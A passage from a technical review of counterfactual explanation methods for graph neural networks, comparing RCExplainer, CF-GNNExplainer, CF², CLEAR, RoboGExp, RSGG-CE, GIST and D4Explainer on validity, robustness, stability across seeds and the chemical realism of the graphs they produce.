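Bajaj and colleagues also tested RCExplainer on node classification by comparing its edge scores with the planted motifs in four synthetic datasets. With λ set to 0.85, which puts most of the weight on L_same, the scores separated motif edges from other edges almost perfectly on all four. This shows that RCExplainer can find the motifs, but not that deleting the selected edges changes the label.

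On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer took 0.01 seconds to explain a graph, compared with 4.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer and 78 seconds for SubgraphX. At these speeds, explaining 1,000 molecules would take 10 seconds with RCExplainer and over an hour with CF-GNNExplainer.

As with CLEAR, the 0.01 seconds excludes training, which made 600 passes through the training graphs. Bajaj and colleagues do not report how long training took. For each hour of it, RCExplainer has to explain about 780 graphs before it saves time overall compared with CF-GNNExplainer. PGExplainer, the factual explainer of Luo and colleagues, explained graphs equally fast because it also trains a network to score edges.

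Mohammadi and colleagues reproduced RCExplainer's results, both with the supplied models and with models they trained themselves. The original link to the code no longer worked, so they obtained a working copy from its developers. They also measured sufficiency, and found that three-edge explanations alone kept the original label for 64% of graphs on Mutagenicity and 52% on NCI1. L_same is supposed to encourage sufficiency, but it had little weight in the settings for graph classification, and three edges may be too few to preserve the pattern.

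### The noise test

To measure robustness, Bajaj and colleagues added random noise to each graph's node features and randomly added or deleted edges. They altered up to 30% of the nodes and edges, and kept only the noisy graphs with the same predicted label as the original. They then explained each noisy graph and compared its edge scores with those in the original explanation.

The comparison treats the eight highest-scoring edges in the original explanation as the correct answer. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random edge from these eight scores higher in the new explanation than a random edge from the rest. An AUC of 1 means the original top eight still rank above all other edges, and random scores would give about 0.5.

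As a smaller example, suppose the original explanation has two top edges, which score 0.9 and 0.6 after noise is added, while three other edges score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The top edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a top edge and another edge, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

RCExplainer had the highest AUC on all three datasets, though PGExplainer was about as good on Mutagenicity. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that PGExplainer did well there because the molecules in Mutagenicity share many structures, such as carbon rings, which it can recognise despite the noise. GNNExplainer did worst on most of the datasets. Its AUC was well below 1 even without noise, because it gives different explanations when run twice on the same graph. Repeating the test with the top 4 and top 12 edges gave similar results.

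The AUC measures only whether the ranking of edges is stable. If all the scores fell by half, the AUC wouldn't change, but some edges would drop below 0.5 and no longer be in the explanation. The test also doesn't check whether deleting the selected edges from the noisy graph lowers the model's confidence.

In addition, the AUC only covers edges that are still in the noisy graph. At the highest noise level, about seven or eight edges change in a BA-2Motifs graph. If the noise deletes half of the original top edges, the AUC excludes them and can still be 1.

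An explainer could be very stable and still reveal nothing about the target model, for example if it ranked chemical bonds from a fixed list. RCExplainer's fidelity is therefore an essential part of the evidence, because a fixed list would be unlikely to lower the model's confidence so consistently.

### Do shared boundaries make explanations robust?

Bajaj and colleagues argue that a search run on a single graph can pick up accidental details of that graph, while a boundary shared by many graphs reflects what they have in common. This is plausible for the same reason that a curve fitted to a thousand points is less sensitive to one bad measurement than a curve fitted to three. But the argument does not establish their stronger claim that the resulting explanations are "inherently robust to noise".

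The argument has a gap because RCExplainer no longer uses the boundaries after training. When noise changes a graph, the target model computes new node embeddings, and f calculates new scores from them. The explanation stays the same only if the embeddings change little and f does not amplify the change. No term in the loss compares a graph's explanation with that of a noisy copy, so training never directly enforces the second part of the definition. R_discrete may help indirectly, since a score near 0 or 1 has further to move before it crosses 0.5.

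There is no proof that limits how much an explanation can change, so the claim rests on experiments. The most relevant one compares RCExplainer with a variant called RCExp-NoLDB, which trains the same network f without boundaries. In place of L_same and L_opp, it uses the target model's confidence in the original label y:

−log p(y | explanation) − η / log p(y | remainder)

RCExplainer had clearly higher fidelity than this variant, and was clearly more robust on BA-2Motifs and NCI1. Both versions train f on the same graphs, so the difference cannot come from sharing a network between graphs.

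But the two versions also differ in the shape of their loss. With η = 1, the second term of the variant's loss is 9.5 when p(y | remainder) is 0.9, 1.4 when it is 0.5, and 0.4 when it is 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on graphs for which the model is still confident after the deletion. L_opp stays between 0 and 1, so no single graph can dominate. Some of RCExplainer's advantage may come from this difference. A cleaner test, which Bajaj and colleagues do not report, would keep L_same and L_opp but give each graph its own boundary instead of a shared region.

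Sharing a network across graphs also seems to contribute to robustness. PGExplainer doesn't use decision boundaries, but it was generally more robust than GNNExplainer, which optimises each explanation separately. Bajaj and colleagues attribute this to PGExplainer's training on many graphs.

The conclusion is also limited because Bajaj and colleagues test robustness with random noise. They motivate the test by citing earlier work on images, in which deliberately chosen, imperceptible changes produced very different explanations while the label stayed the same. Random changes are much less likely to hit a model's weak points, so a method can have a high average AUC under random noise even if changing one particular edge would completely alter its explanation.

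Keeping only noisy graphs with an unchanged label makes sense, because a new label needs a new explanation. However, the target model's reason for predicting a label can change even when the label doesn't. If noise breaks one pattern and creates another that supports the same label, a good explanation should change, but that change would lower its AUC.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard. Their "robust counterfactual witness" is a part of the graph that is both a factual and a counterfactual explanation, and remains both after any change to at most k pairs of nodes. For a graph with 25 nodes and k = 2, the explanation must hold for up to 45,150 altered graphs. Qiu and colleagues require the original explanation to keep working on the altered graph, whereas the noise test for RCExplainer checks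 whether the method would choose similar edges again.

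## What robustness means and how far it has been shown

Researchers use "robust" for several properties of counterfactual explanations. For example, RCExplainer's noise test and the witnesses of Qiu and colleagues concern different properties. The table separates five claims about robustness.

| Claim | What changes | What has to stay the same | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability under noise | The graph, at random | The explanation | After a change elsewhere in a molecule, the explainer selects a carbon ring instead of the NO₂ group |
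| Validity on altered graphs | The graph | The effect of the original edits | The same deletion no longer flips the label once the molecule has an extra bond |
| Validity after retraining | The target model | The label of the counterfactual | An applicant raises her income as advised, but the lender's retrained model still refuses her |
| Resistance to an attacker | The graph, in the most damaging way | The explanation or its effect | One well-chosen edge ruins an explanation that survives most random changes |
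| Consistency across seeds | The explainer's random seed | The explanation | Two runs on the same molecule select different bonds |

### One property without another

A toy model like the one used for CF-GNNExplainer shows how an explanation can have one of these properties without the others. The model classifies a node v as part of a motif when its score is positive. The node's own features contribute −1 to the score, the edges to a and b add 3 and 2, and the edge to c subtracts 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Deleting the edge to a is the only single deletion that flips the label, because it lowers the score to −0.5.

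Suppose noise deletes the edge to c, which raises the score to 4. The edge to a still contributes most, so the explanation would count as perfectly stable in a test that compares edge rankings. But deleting that edge now leaves a score of 1, which doesn't change the label, so the explanation is not valid on the altered graph.

Now suppose the graph stays the same, but retraining increases the contribution of b from 2 to 2.6. The model still places v in the motif, with a score of 3.1. Deleting the edge to a lowers the score to only 0.1, so the old counterfactual fails.

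Explanations can also be valid without being consistent. If a node's own features contribute −3 and each of its two edges adds 2, deleting either edge flips the label. An explainer that picks one of the edges at random always gives a valid explanation, but two runs may return different edges.

Robustness to random noise is also weak evidence of robustness to attackers. A "flip" adds an edge between two unconnected nodes or deletes the edge between two connected ones. If only one of the 300 possible flips in a 25-node graph would break an explanation, a random flip has a 1 in 300 chance of breaking it, while an attacker who knows the model finds that flip every time.

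### The first benchmark of graph counterfactual explainers

At ICLR 2024, Kosan and colleagues presented the first benchmark that includes counterfactual explainers for GNNs. It covers CF-GNNExplainer, CF², RCExplainer and CLEAR, and seven factual explainers. The main target models were three-layer GCNs. For the counterfactual tests, Kosan and colleagues set CF²'s parameter α to 0 so that the method optimised only for changing the label.

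They report the share of graphs whose label did not change, so validity is 100% minus that share. This gives the following results for graph classification:

| Dataset | RCExplainer: validity | Edits | CF²: validity | Edits | CLEAR: validity | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 60% | 1.1 | 10% | 1.0 | 45% | 17 |
| Mutagenicity | 60% | 1.0 | 50% | 2.8 | Out of memory | – |
| AIDS | 9% | 1.0 | 2% | 5.3 | 16% | 165 |
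| PROTEINS | 4% | 1.0 | 0% | – | Out of memory | – |
| IMDB-B | 28% | 1.0 | 19% | 8.6 | 4% | 219 |
| Ogbg-molhiv | 10% | 1.0 | 4% | 10.5 | Out of memory | – |

The original RCExplainer paper reported fidelity but not validity, and these figures show why validity matters. When RCExplainer succeeds, it usually needs only one deletion, but it fails for more than 70% of graphs on four of the six datasets. CLEAR does better on AIDS, but it makes about ten times as many edits as the average molecule has edges.

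For node classification, CF-GNNExplainer had a validity of 50% on Tree-Cycles, 91% on Tree-Grid and 63% on BA-Shapes. Lucic and colleagues had reported 79%, 93% and 61%. Kosan and colleagues describe CF-GNNExplainer as consistently better than CF², although on BA-Shapes CF² changed more labels (75% validity) and deleted about three times as many edges.

### The Jaccard score

To measure stability, Kosan and colleagues compare two sets of edges, E and E′, using their Jaccard similarity:

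stability = (number of edges in both E and E′) / (number of edges in E or E′ or both)

The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if two runs of a factual explainer each select ten edges and share seven, they select 13 different edges in total, and the score is 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

For counterfactual explainers, however, they compare the whole counterfactual graphs instead of the edits, which makes the scores much higher. If two runs each delete a different edge from a molecule with 31 edges, about the average for Mutagenicity, each counterfactual has 30 edges and the two share 29. The score is 29/31 ≈ 0.94, even though the two runs deleted different edges. Comparing the deleted edges would give 0/2 = 0.

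Two counterfactuals that each delete a different single edge from a graph with M edges have a score of (M − 2)/M. RCExplainer almost always deletes one edge, so this is a useful baseline for its results. The table gives the baseline for an average graph in each dataset. The last two columns give the range of RCExplainer's scores when only the seed changes, and when a different GNN architecture replaces the GCN.

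| Dataset | Mean edges | Score if the deletions always differ | Across seeds | Across architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.90 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.94 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94–0.95 |
| AIDS | 16 | 0.88 | 0.84–0.96 | 0.89 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |

On MUTAG, different seeds usually led to the same deletion. On Mutagenicity, a score of 0.96 could mean that the seeds disagreed on about 60% of molecules. These estimates are rough because the graphs for which RCExplainer succeeds may be larger or smaller than average.

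The scores across architectures are close to what would be expected if each architecture led to a different deletion. These scores therefore do not support the conclusion Kosan and colleagues draw from the high values, that RCExplainer is "agnostic" to how an architecture combines messages. The paper's results for factual explanations are more informative because they compare only the selected edges. When RCExplainer selected ten edges in Mutagenicity molecules, its scores across architectures were between 0.46 and 0.56, which means that about six or seven of the edges were the same.

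Explanations can differ between architectures without the explainer being at fault. Two GNNs can reach the same label from different parts of a graph, and a good explainer should show this difference.

### Noise, seeds and architectures

In the main noise test, Kosan and colleagues added random edges to each graph. RCExplainer kept the highest validity and the smallest explanations as the noise increased. Its Jaccard scores were almost the same as those of CF², which had the advantage of rerunning its search on each noisy graph. CLEAR's counterfactuals changed a great deal on IMDB-B.

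These Jaccard scores are also hard to interpret. If noise adds five edges to a graph with 31, and the explainer deletes the same edge before and after, the two counterfactuals have 30 and 35 edges. Unless the calculation leaves out the added edges, the score is 30/35 ≈ 0.86, even though the explanation has not changed.

Noise in the node features had a more surprising effect on MUTAG. RCExplainer's validity was 60% without noise, but it found no counterfactuals after random changes to the features of 10%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the nodes. Kosan and colleagues point out that RCExplainer considers only changes to edges. This cannot be the whole reason, because on Mutagenicity its validity fell only from 60% to about 50% under the same kind of noise. MUTAG has just 188 molecules, about 19 of them in the test set.

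CLEAR's validity on MUTAG stayed at 45% at every noise level, but from 20% noise onward, its counterfactuals had a Jaccard score of only about 0.55 with the originals. CLEAR therefore still changed labels as often, but with different edits.

CLEAR was also the least consistent across seeds, with scores of about 0.54 on MUTAG, 0.28 on IMDB-B and 0.19 on AIDS. This is partly because two runs that each change over a hundred pairs of nodes have many opportunities to differ. GNNExplainer was the least consistent of the factual explainers. It scored about 0.18 on IMDB-B, meaning that two runs selecting ten edges each had about three in common.

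Validity changed little with the seed on most datasets, but it depended heavily on the target model's architecture. On AIDS, RCExplainer succeeded for 90% of molecules when the target model was a graph attention network and 7% with a graph isomorphism network. On Ogbg-molhiv, its validity was 10% with a GCN and 80% with GraphSAGE.

Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer for high-stakes applications because its results were consistent across runs and under noise. But the scores for stability across seeds cover only graphs for which both runs found a counterfactual. On AIDS with a GCN, that is at most 9% of molecules, and RCExplainer finds no counterfactual for the rest.

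The benchmark also barely tests RCExplainer's use of shared decision boundaries. Its target models have a single layer between the graph embedding and the class scores. If that layer is linear, a two-class model has only one decision boundary, so RCExplainer had no others to combine with it.

### Retraining without the explanation

Kosan and colleagues also tested whether the edges in factual explanations are essential for the task. They removed each graph's explanation, trained a new GNN on what was left, and divided its accuracy by the original model's. The ratio was often close to 1. For SubgraphX on Mutagenicity, it was 0.99 even after they removed ten edges, about a third of the edges in an average molecule. However, they consider their SubgraphX figures unreliable because these cover few graphs.

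They interpret this as evidence that the explainers "hardly capture the real cause" of the predictions. This conclusion is too strong, because the new model may have learned a different rule. Suppose the mutagenic molecules in a dataset all contain both an NO₂ group and a certain ring. If the original model relies on the NO₂ group, an explanation that selects it is correct. A model trained without the NO₂ groups could be just as accurate by using the ring. If the removal deletes edges but keeps nodes, the new model can also still detect the nitrogen and oxygen atoms.

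The result supports their more modest conclusion that the data contain more signals than one explanation captures. A chemist should not read a factual explanation of one model as a list of everything that makes a molecule mutagenic.

### Molecules that fall apart

Most molecules are connected, so a path of bonds joins any two atoms. Kosan and colleagues counted the counterfactual molecules that were still connected and compared this with the number expected from the test set. On Mutagenicity, they expected 233 for RCExplainer and found 70, and they expected 207 for CF² and found none. Both explainers also produced significantly fewer than expected on AIDS, but the differences on MUTAG were small enough to be due to chance.

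Deleting edges naturally causes this, because removing any bond outside a ring splits the molecule in two. The target model assigned the new label to a graph that contains both pieces, so the label could change again if a chemist reads the split as an instruction and removes the smaller piece.

In two examples from MUTAG, CLEAR's counterfactuals broke valence rules for both molecules, and CF²'s broke them for one. For the other molecule, CF² removed the NO₂ group with three edits, while RCExplainer flipped the label with one. The chemists whom Kosan and colleagues consulted preferred CF²'s larger explanation because it removed the whole group.

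### Witnesses that survive any small change

All of these results are averages over random changes. Qiu and colleagues instead ask for an explanation that works after every possible change up to a certain size. Their robust counterfactual witness applies to node classification. For a node v with the label l, a subgraph W of the graph G is a k-robust counterfactual witness if

1. the target model still gives v the label l when it sees only W;
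2. the model gives v a different label when it sees G without the edges of W;
3. after any flips of at most k pairs of nodes outside W, the model still gives v the label l on the whole altered graph, and conditions 1 and 2 still hold.

In the toy model, the edge to a is a witness if no flips are allowed. By itself it gives a score of 2, and without it the score is −0.5. It fails for k = 1 because, if the edge to c is also deleted, the remaining graph scores 1 and keeps the original label. The edges to a and b together are a witness for k = 1 if flips can only delete edges. By themselves they give a score of 4, and without them the score is −2.5, or −1 if the edge to c is also deleted. This explanation is more robust but twice as large as the nearest counterfactual.

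The first two conditions are easy to check because each takes only one run of the target model. Checking the third is NP-hard in general. Qiu and colleagues show this using the problem of choosing the k new links that most raise a web page's PageRank score, which is known to be hard. Finding a witness is co-NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Qiu and colleagues only outline the two hardness proofs.

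They identify an easier case for a type of GNN called APPNP. It calculates scores for every node from that node's own features, and then averages the scores across the graph. The weights in the average come from personalised PageRank, which favours nodes that a random walk starting at v often visits. For v to keep the label l rather than another label c, the following margin must stay positive:

margin = sum over nodes u of (weight of u) × (score of u for l − score of u for c)

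For example, if three nodes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and score differences of 2, −1 and 1, the margin is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. If a flip changes the weights to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the margin falls to 0.1 but stays positive, so the label does not change. When there is also a limit on flips per node, an algorithm can find the most damaging set of flips in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the graph. The algorithm enforces the limit per node but not the total limit of k, so it rejects any case in which the most damaging set has more than k flips. This can exclude some valid witnesses.

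The shortcut can also accept a subgraph that is not a robust witness. The algorithm checks that v keeps its label on the altered graph, and Qiu and colleagues infer that removing the witness will then still change the label. This does not follow. In the toy model, with only the edge to a as the witness, deleting b leaves a score of 0.5 and deleting c leaves 4, so v keeps its label either way, but once c is deleted, removing a no longer changes the label. The same can happen in an APPNP. One example, with α (the weight on the graph in its PageRank formula) set to 0.5, is a node with a score difference of −1 whose three neighbours have differences of 6, 4 and −1 and no other edges.

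### How RoboGExp builds a witness

The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues, RoboGExp, looks for one witness that covers a whole set of test nodes:

1. Start with the test nodes and no edges.
2. For the next test node, find the pairs outside the witness whose flips would do most to change its label.
3. Add these pairs to the witness, which protects them from flips.
4. Check whether the result is a robust witness. If so, go on to the next test node; otherwise, return the whole graph.

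In the toy model, the search adds the edge to a first, because it is the only edge whose deletion alone flips the label. If the search then looks for another edge to protect, it should choose the edge to b, whose deletion now brings the score closest to zero. These two edges form the witness described above for k = 1. A parallel version divides a large graph among several processors. Each processor searches its own part for damaging flips, and one such flip is enough to reject a candidate.

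Qiu and colleagues count the whole graph as a trivial witness because it leaves nothing outside to flip. This is true for deletions, but the definition also allows insertions. A witness cannot protect against the insertion of a missing edge, because that edge is not part of any subgraph.

The target models in the experiments were GCNs, not the APPNPs of the easier case, and the flips were mainly deletions. The main comparison used 20 test nodes from CiteSeer, with k = 20. Qiu and colleagues altered the graph and reran each explainer. They measured the change as the number of edits needed to turn the old explanation into the new one, divided by the size of the larger explanation. In this table, necessity is the drop in the share of test nodes with the original label when the explanation is removed. The loss is the same drop when only the explanation is kept.

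| Explainer | Change in explanation | Necessity | Loss | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGExp | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 66 |
| CF² | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 132 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 78 |

RoboGExp's explanations changed about half as much as those from the other methods, and they were also the smallest. They remained the most stable for every k between 4 and 20. RoboGExp took 59% as long to run as CF-GNNExplainer and 12% as long as CF². On a Reddit network with about 115 million edges, using ten threads instead of two cut its running time by 71%. The comparison did not include RCExplainer because no code was available for node classification.

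However, the experiment measures stability under noise, while the definition requires a witness to remain valid on altered graphs. Qiu and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would keep the original witness and count how many altered graphs it still explains. True witnesses would also have a necessity of 1 and a loss of 0. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference between these values and the reported ones to test nodes that have only trivial witnesses.

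The guarantee also cannot be established at this scale if doing so requires trying every set of flips. CiteSeer has 9,104 edges, which gives about 10⁶⁰ ways to delete 20 of them. Many of these edges are too far from the test nodes to matter, but the remaining combinations are still too many to check. The results therefore show that RoboGExp finds comparatively stable explanations, but not that they survive every change of 20 edges.

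### Attackers

Kosan and colleagues tested factual explainers, but not counterfactual ones, on graphs altered by an attack on the classifier. Explanations changed more than they did under random noise, and GNNExplainer was again among the worst affected. This is only a mild test of resistance to an attacker, because the attack could query the target model just once and is usually meant to change the label rather than the explanation. The attack could also delete edges, whereas the random noise only added them, so the larger effect may have come from the deletions.

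The 2025 study by Mohammadi and colleagues has "robustness" and "adversarial influence" in its title, but it tested two existing attack methods as rival explainers and did not attack any explanations. The comparison is possible because both kinds of method look for small changes that alter a prediction. On BA-Shapes, one attack changed more labels than CF² or CF-GNNExplainer when only a few deletions were allowed. On Mutagenicity, the other attack covered fewer molecules than GCFExplainer and needed more edits. These results compare how well the methods find counterfactuals, but do not show whether an explanation would withstand an attack.

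Mohammadi and colleagues' attempts to reproduce earlier work are more relevant to robustness. CF² changed between 58% and 90% of labels, depending on the target model's accuracy and how the data was prepared. CF-GNNExplainer matched its published results only after they retuned its settings.

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) continues research on formal guarantees by studying explainable GNNs whose input graphs an attacker can change.

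### When the target model changes

A counterfactual that serves as advice has to remain valid after the model changes, since a lender may retrain its model before an applicant has had time to raise her income. Kosan and colleagues compared explanations across architectures, but they ran the explainer again on each new model, so they did not test whether an earlier counterfactual still held. Qiu and colleagues define their witnesses for a fixed model, so their work does not address retraining either.

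The clearest evidence comes from tabular data rather than graphs. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets, including medical records and credit applications. They tested each counterfactual, unchanged, on 25 altered models for each of eight kinds of change. Some models had slightly different parameters, while others had a new random starting point, resampled training data or a different architecture. They measured robustness as the share of altered models that still gave the counterfactual the desired label, averaged over the counterfactuals that worked on the original model.

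One method, APΔS, has a probabilistic guarantee of robustness to small random changes in the model's parameters. On the breast cancer dataset, its robustness was 94% for such changes, 16% for new architectures and 11% for models trained from a new starting point. The guarantee covers only the mildest kind of change, so the two low figures don't contradict it. Small parameter changes altered about 1% of the model's predictions on the test data, while resampling the training data altered about 5%.

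Other methods were much more robust. RobX, which moves a counterfactual toward a training example where the prediction is stable, scored at least 99.4% for every dataset and kind of change. As with the witnesses, the more robust explanations were larger. RobX's counterfactuals were the furthest from the original input, and APΔS's were the closest.

Kostrzewa and Zięba also multiply robustness by the share of requests for which a method finds a valid counterfactual. On a wine-quality dataset, this reduced one method's score from 93% to 68%. RCExplainer has a validity of 9% on the AIDS dataset, so by the same calculation its score there could not exceed 9%, even if every counterfactual survived retraining.

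To prepare for retraining, *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generator on the combined predictions of an ensemble of plausible models. The user sets the minimum average probability that the ensemble must assign to the desired label, and a higher minimum requires more robustness. This method is not specific to graphs either.

The same test would be easy to run on graphs by retraining the GNN several times, keeping the counterfactual graphs fixed, and counting how many keep their new label. Explainers that stop just past the decision boundary would probably do badly. CF-GNNExplainer's loss gives no reward for going further once the label has changed, so a small change in the model could undo the result, as it did in the toy example. In a two-class problem, CF² continues until the original label's probability is 0.25 or less, which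 should leave more room for the model to change.

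## Keeping counterfactual graphs realistic

A counterfactual can change the label and still be a graph that could not exist. A realistic counterfactual obeys the rules of its domain and resembles the graphs in the data. Several later explainers train generators to produce such counterfactuals, and they differ in what they learn from the data and in how much of a molecule they can represent.

### What a molecule requires

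The rules are clearest in chemistry. The atoms should form one connected molecule and obey the valence rules that MEG enforces. A double bond counts as two of the four bonds that a carbon atom can form, so checking valence requires knowing the type of every bond.

A binary adjacency matrix does not record bond types, because a 1 means only that two atoms share a bond. Benzene and cyclohexane can therefore have the same matrix. The matrix also cannot distinguish a carbon with three single bonds from one with two double bonds and a single bond, which is impossible because the total of five exceeds carbon's limit of four. To represent these differences, the matrix needs five possible values for each pair of atoms: no bond, single, double, triple and aromatic (the type of bond in a benzene ring).

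Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, checked the molecules produced by explainers that use binary matrices, which don't record bond types. They had to assume that every added edge was a single bond, the most common type and the least likely to break a valence rule. They then tested each molecule with RDKit, a chemistry program. Even among the original molecules, only 97.6% pass in Mutagenicity and 89% in Benzene, where a limit of 25 atoms cuts some rings in half.

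A graph can obey the rules of its domain and still be atypical. A chain of twenty oxygen atoms satisfies valence rules, for example, but would be out of place in a dataset of drug-like molecules. Many other domains have no firm rules, so the only available test is whether a graph resembles the data.

Resemblance to the training data also matters because a GNN's predictions are unreliable on unfamiliar graphs, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *D4Explainer*. In their example, the target model distinguishes trees from cycles, and CF-GNNExplainer deletes edges from a tree until the model classifies it as a "cycle". The edited graph contains no cycle, so the user learns little about what the model normally treats as one.

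Researchers often measure resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares two collections of graphs by the distribution of some statistic, such as the number of edges per node, and is zero if the distributions are the same. This is a loose test, since a few carbon atoms with an impossible number of bonds hardly change the distribution.

### RSGG-CE: learning from the opposite class

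*Robust Stochastic Graph Generator for Counterfactual Explanations* (AAAI 2024) introduces RSGG-CE, an explainer built as a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. To explain the label "tree", the generator edits trees, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the edited trees from real graphs of the opposite class, "cyclic". The generator learns to make this difficult, so its edits should turn trees into realistic cyclic graphs. Each class needs its own generator.

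The generator outputs a number between −1 and 1 for every pair of nodes, and RSGG-CE adds it to the pair's entry in the adjacency matrix. An existing edge with an output of −0.8 gets a value of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a missing edge with an output of 0.7 gets a value of 0.7. RSGG-CE uses these sums as edge probabilities, so it can both delete and add edges.

RSGG-CE's training loss uses the target model only to check whether a generated graph has a new label. Unlike CLEAR, RSGG-CE therefore needs no gradients from the target model.

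To produce a counterfactual, RSGG-CE samples the edges in a partial order, meaning that one group comes before another but the order within each group is free:

1. Start with no edges, and decide at random whether to keep each original edge, using its probability.
2. Go through the pairs that had no edge in the original, and decide whether to add each one.
3. After each decision in step 2, ask the target model for a label, and stop as soon as it changes.
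4. If the label never changes, return the original graph.

If deletions alone are enough to flip the label, RSGG-CE detects this at the first check and adds at most one edge. This order limits unnecessary additions but not deletions, because the first check comes after RSGG-CE has sampled all the original edges.

In the paper's experiments, RSGG-CE had a validity of 88.5% on Tree-Cycles, compared with 53% for MEG, the next best method. On brain networks from 101 children, its validity was 60.3%, ahead of CLEAR's 55.4%. It also made the fewest edits, averaging 11 on Tree-Cycles and 235 on the brain networks.

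Eleven edits is still a lot for Tree-Cycles, where the nearest counterfactual takes about one edit on average. The graphs are connected and have 28 nodes, so the trees among them have 27 edges. The average graph has 27.6 edges and about half the graphs are trees, so a cyclic graph has just over one surplus edge on average. Deleting the surplus edges leaves a tree, and adding any edge to a tree creates a cycle.

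The word "robust" in the title refers to four experiments that changed the size and difficulty of Tree-Cycles. They varied the number of nodes in each cycle from 3 to 28, the number of cycles from 2 to 32, the size of the graphs from 28 to 512 nodes, and the number of graphs from 100 to 8,000. Each experiment measured validity and the number of edits. Validity rose as the cycles grew. Adding more cycles lowered validity slightly and required more edits. This is evidence that RSGG-CE works at different scales. The experiments did not add noise to a graph and compare explanations, retrain the target model, or simulate an attacker, so they are not evidence of any of the kinds of robustness described in the previous section.

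The evidence on realism is also indirect. The RSGG-CE paper calls its counterfactuals plausible, but its experiments include no molecules, and its metrics cover validity, edits and running time, not resemblance to the data. RSGG-CE took 0.08 seconds per graph on Tree-Cycles and 80 seconds on the brain networks, not counting the 500 training passes.

### GIST: starting on the other side

Most explainers start from the original graph and move toward the decision boundary. GIST, the method introduced in *Graph Inverse Style Transfer for Counterfactual Explainability* (Prenkaj, Zaradoukas and Kasneci, 2025), instead starts from a known graph H that already has a different label and makes it more like the original graph G. The name comes from image style transfer, which can repaint a photograph in an artist's style.

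GIST takes its "content" from H and its "style" from G. The style is the spectrum of G, the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix. In its simplest form, the Laplacian is D − A, where D has each node's number of edges on its diagonal. The eigenvalues summarise a graph's overall shape without identifying individual nodes. For example, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph.

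A neural network receives H and outputs new node features and a probability for every edge. Its training minimises

loss = α × L_content + (1 − α) × L_style

L_content measures how far the new graph's features and edges are from those of H. L_style adds up the differences between the new graph's eigenvalues and those of G. The loss doesn't include the target model. GIST uses that model only to find an H with a different label, so it doesn't need the model's gradients.

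Prenkaj and colleagues prove that if G and H are both connected, a graph whose Laplacian is a weighted average of theirs is connected too. But this average usually has fractional edge weights. Suppose G is a triangle, with eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, and H is a path of three nodes, with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. If H is given a weight of α = 0.9, the average has eigenvalues 0, 1.2 and 3. It is a triangle in which one edge has a weight of 0.1, and no unweighted graph with three nodes has this spectrum. GIST draws each edge of its final graph at random, so the proof does not guarantee that this graph is connected. In practice, its spectrum was close to the average's, with a mean error of about 0.002 on the AIDS dataset.

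Prenkaj and colleagues compared GIST with four other explainers on eight datasets. GIST had the highest validity on four and tied for the highest on the other four, with values from 79% on PROTEINS to 100% on BA-Shapes. But an explainer that returned H unchanged would have 100% validity and, as long as H is a real graph, perfect realism, so the important measure is how far GIST moves from H toward G.

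The default setting, α = 0.9, puts most of the weight on staying near H. On the AIDS dataset, raising α increased both validity and the number of edits between the counterfactual and G. GIST is therefore better suited to producing a plausible graph from another class than to finding the one nearest to G. The spectrum does not help with valence either, because it does not depend on the elements or bond types.

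GIST also doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same as H's on the way back. Prenkaj and colleagues acknowledge this for datasets with several classes, but say that the label at least remains different from G's. The loss doesn't enforce that either, and the 79% validity on PROTEINS shows that the label often ends up the same as G's. The experiments took about 450 hours of computing in total.

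### D4Explainer: adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models learn by repairing damaged examples. D4Explainer applies this idea to the edges of a graph, which it damages in steps. At each step, every pair of nodes has a small chance of gaining an edge if it has none, or losing the one it has. If that chance is 10%, a pair has a 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% chance of differing from the original after two steps. After many steps this approaches 50%, and the damaged graph holds almost no information about the original.

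A neural network receives the noisy graph, the original node features and the noise level, and outputs a probability for every edge of the clean graph. An ordinary diffusion model would be trained to recover the original. D4Explainer adds a second aim:

loss = L_dist + α × L_cf

L_dist is the cross-entropy between the original edges and the network's output, averaged over noise levels. L_cf is −log(1 − p(y | G′)), where p(y | G′) is the probability the target model gives the original label y. L_cf is 2.30 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.11 when it is 0.1. The network therefore learns to restore most of the graph but replace the parts that support the original label. Different random noise leads to different counterfactuals for the same graph.

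The distribution term is less direct than its name suggests. It rewards the network for restoring the input graph, and does not test whether the finished counterfactual is typical of its new class. Any realism comes from what the network has learned by repairing many graphs. (The paper also says that the weights in L_dist favour high noise levels. The published formula does the opposite, since the weight falls as the noise increases.)

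Chen, Wu and colleagues tested D4Explainer on eight datasets. They measured validity at edit limits from 0 to 30% of the edges, and D4Explainer had the best overall score on every dataset except Mutag, where CF-GNNExplainer did better. For realism, they added up the MMD (lower is better) for three statistics: edges per node, clustering (how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other) and the spectrum. D4Explainer scored 0.086 on BBBP and 0.136 on the molecules of NCI1, compared with 0.126 and 0.163 for CF-GNNExplainer. On Mutag, a factual explainer called SAExplainer scored slightly better than D4Explainer.

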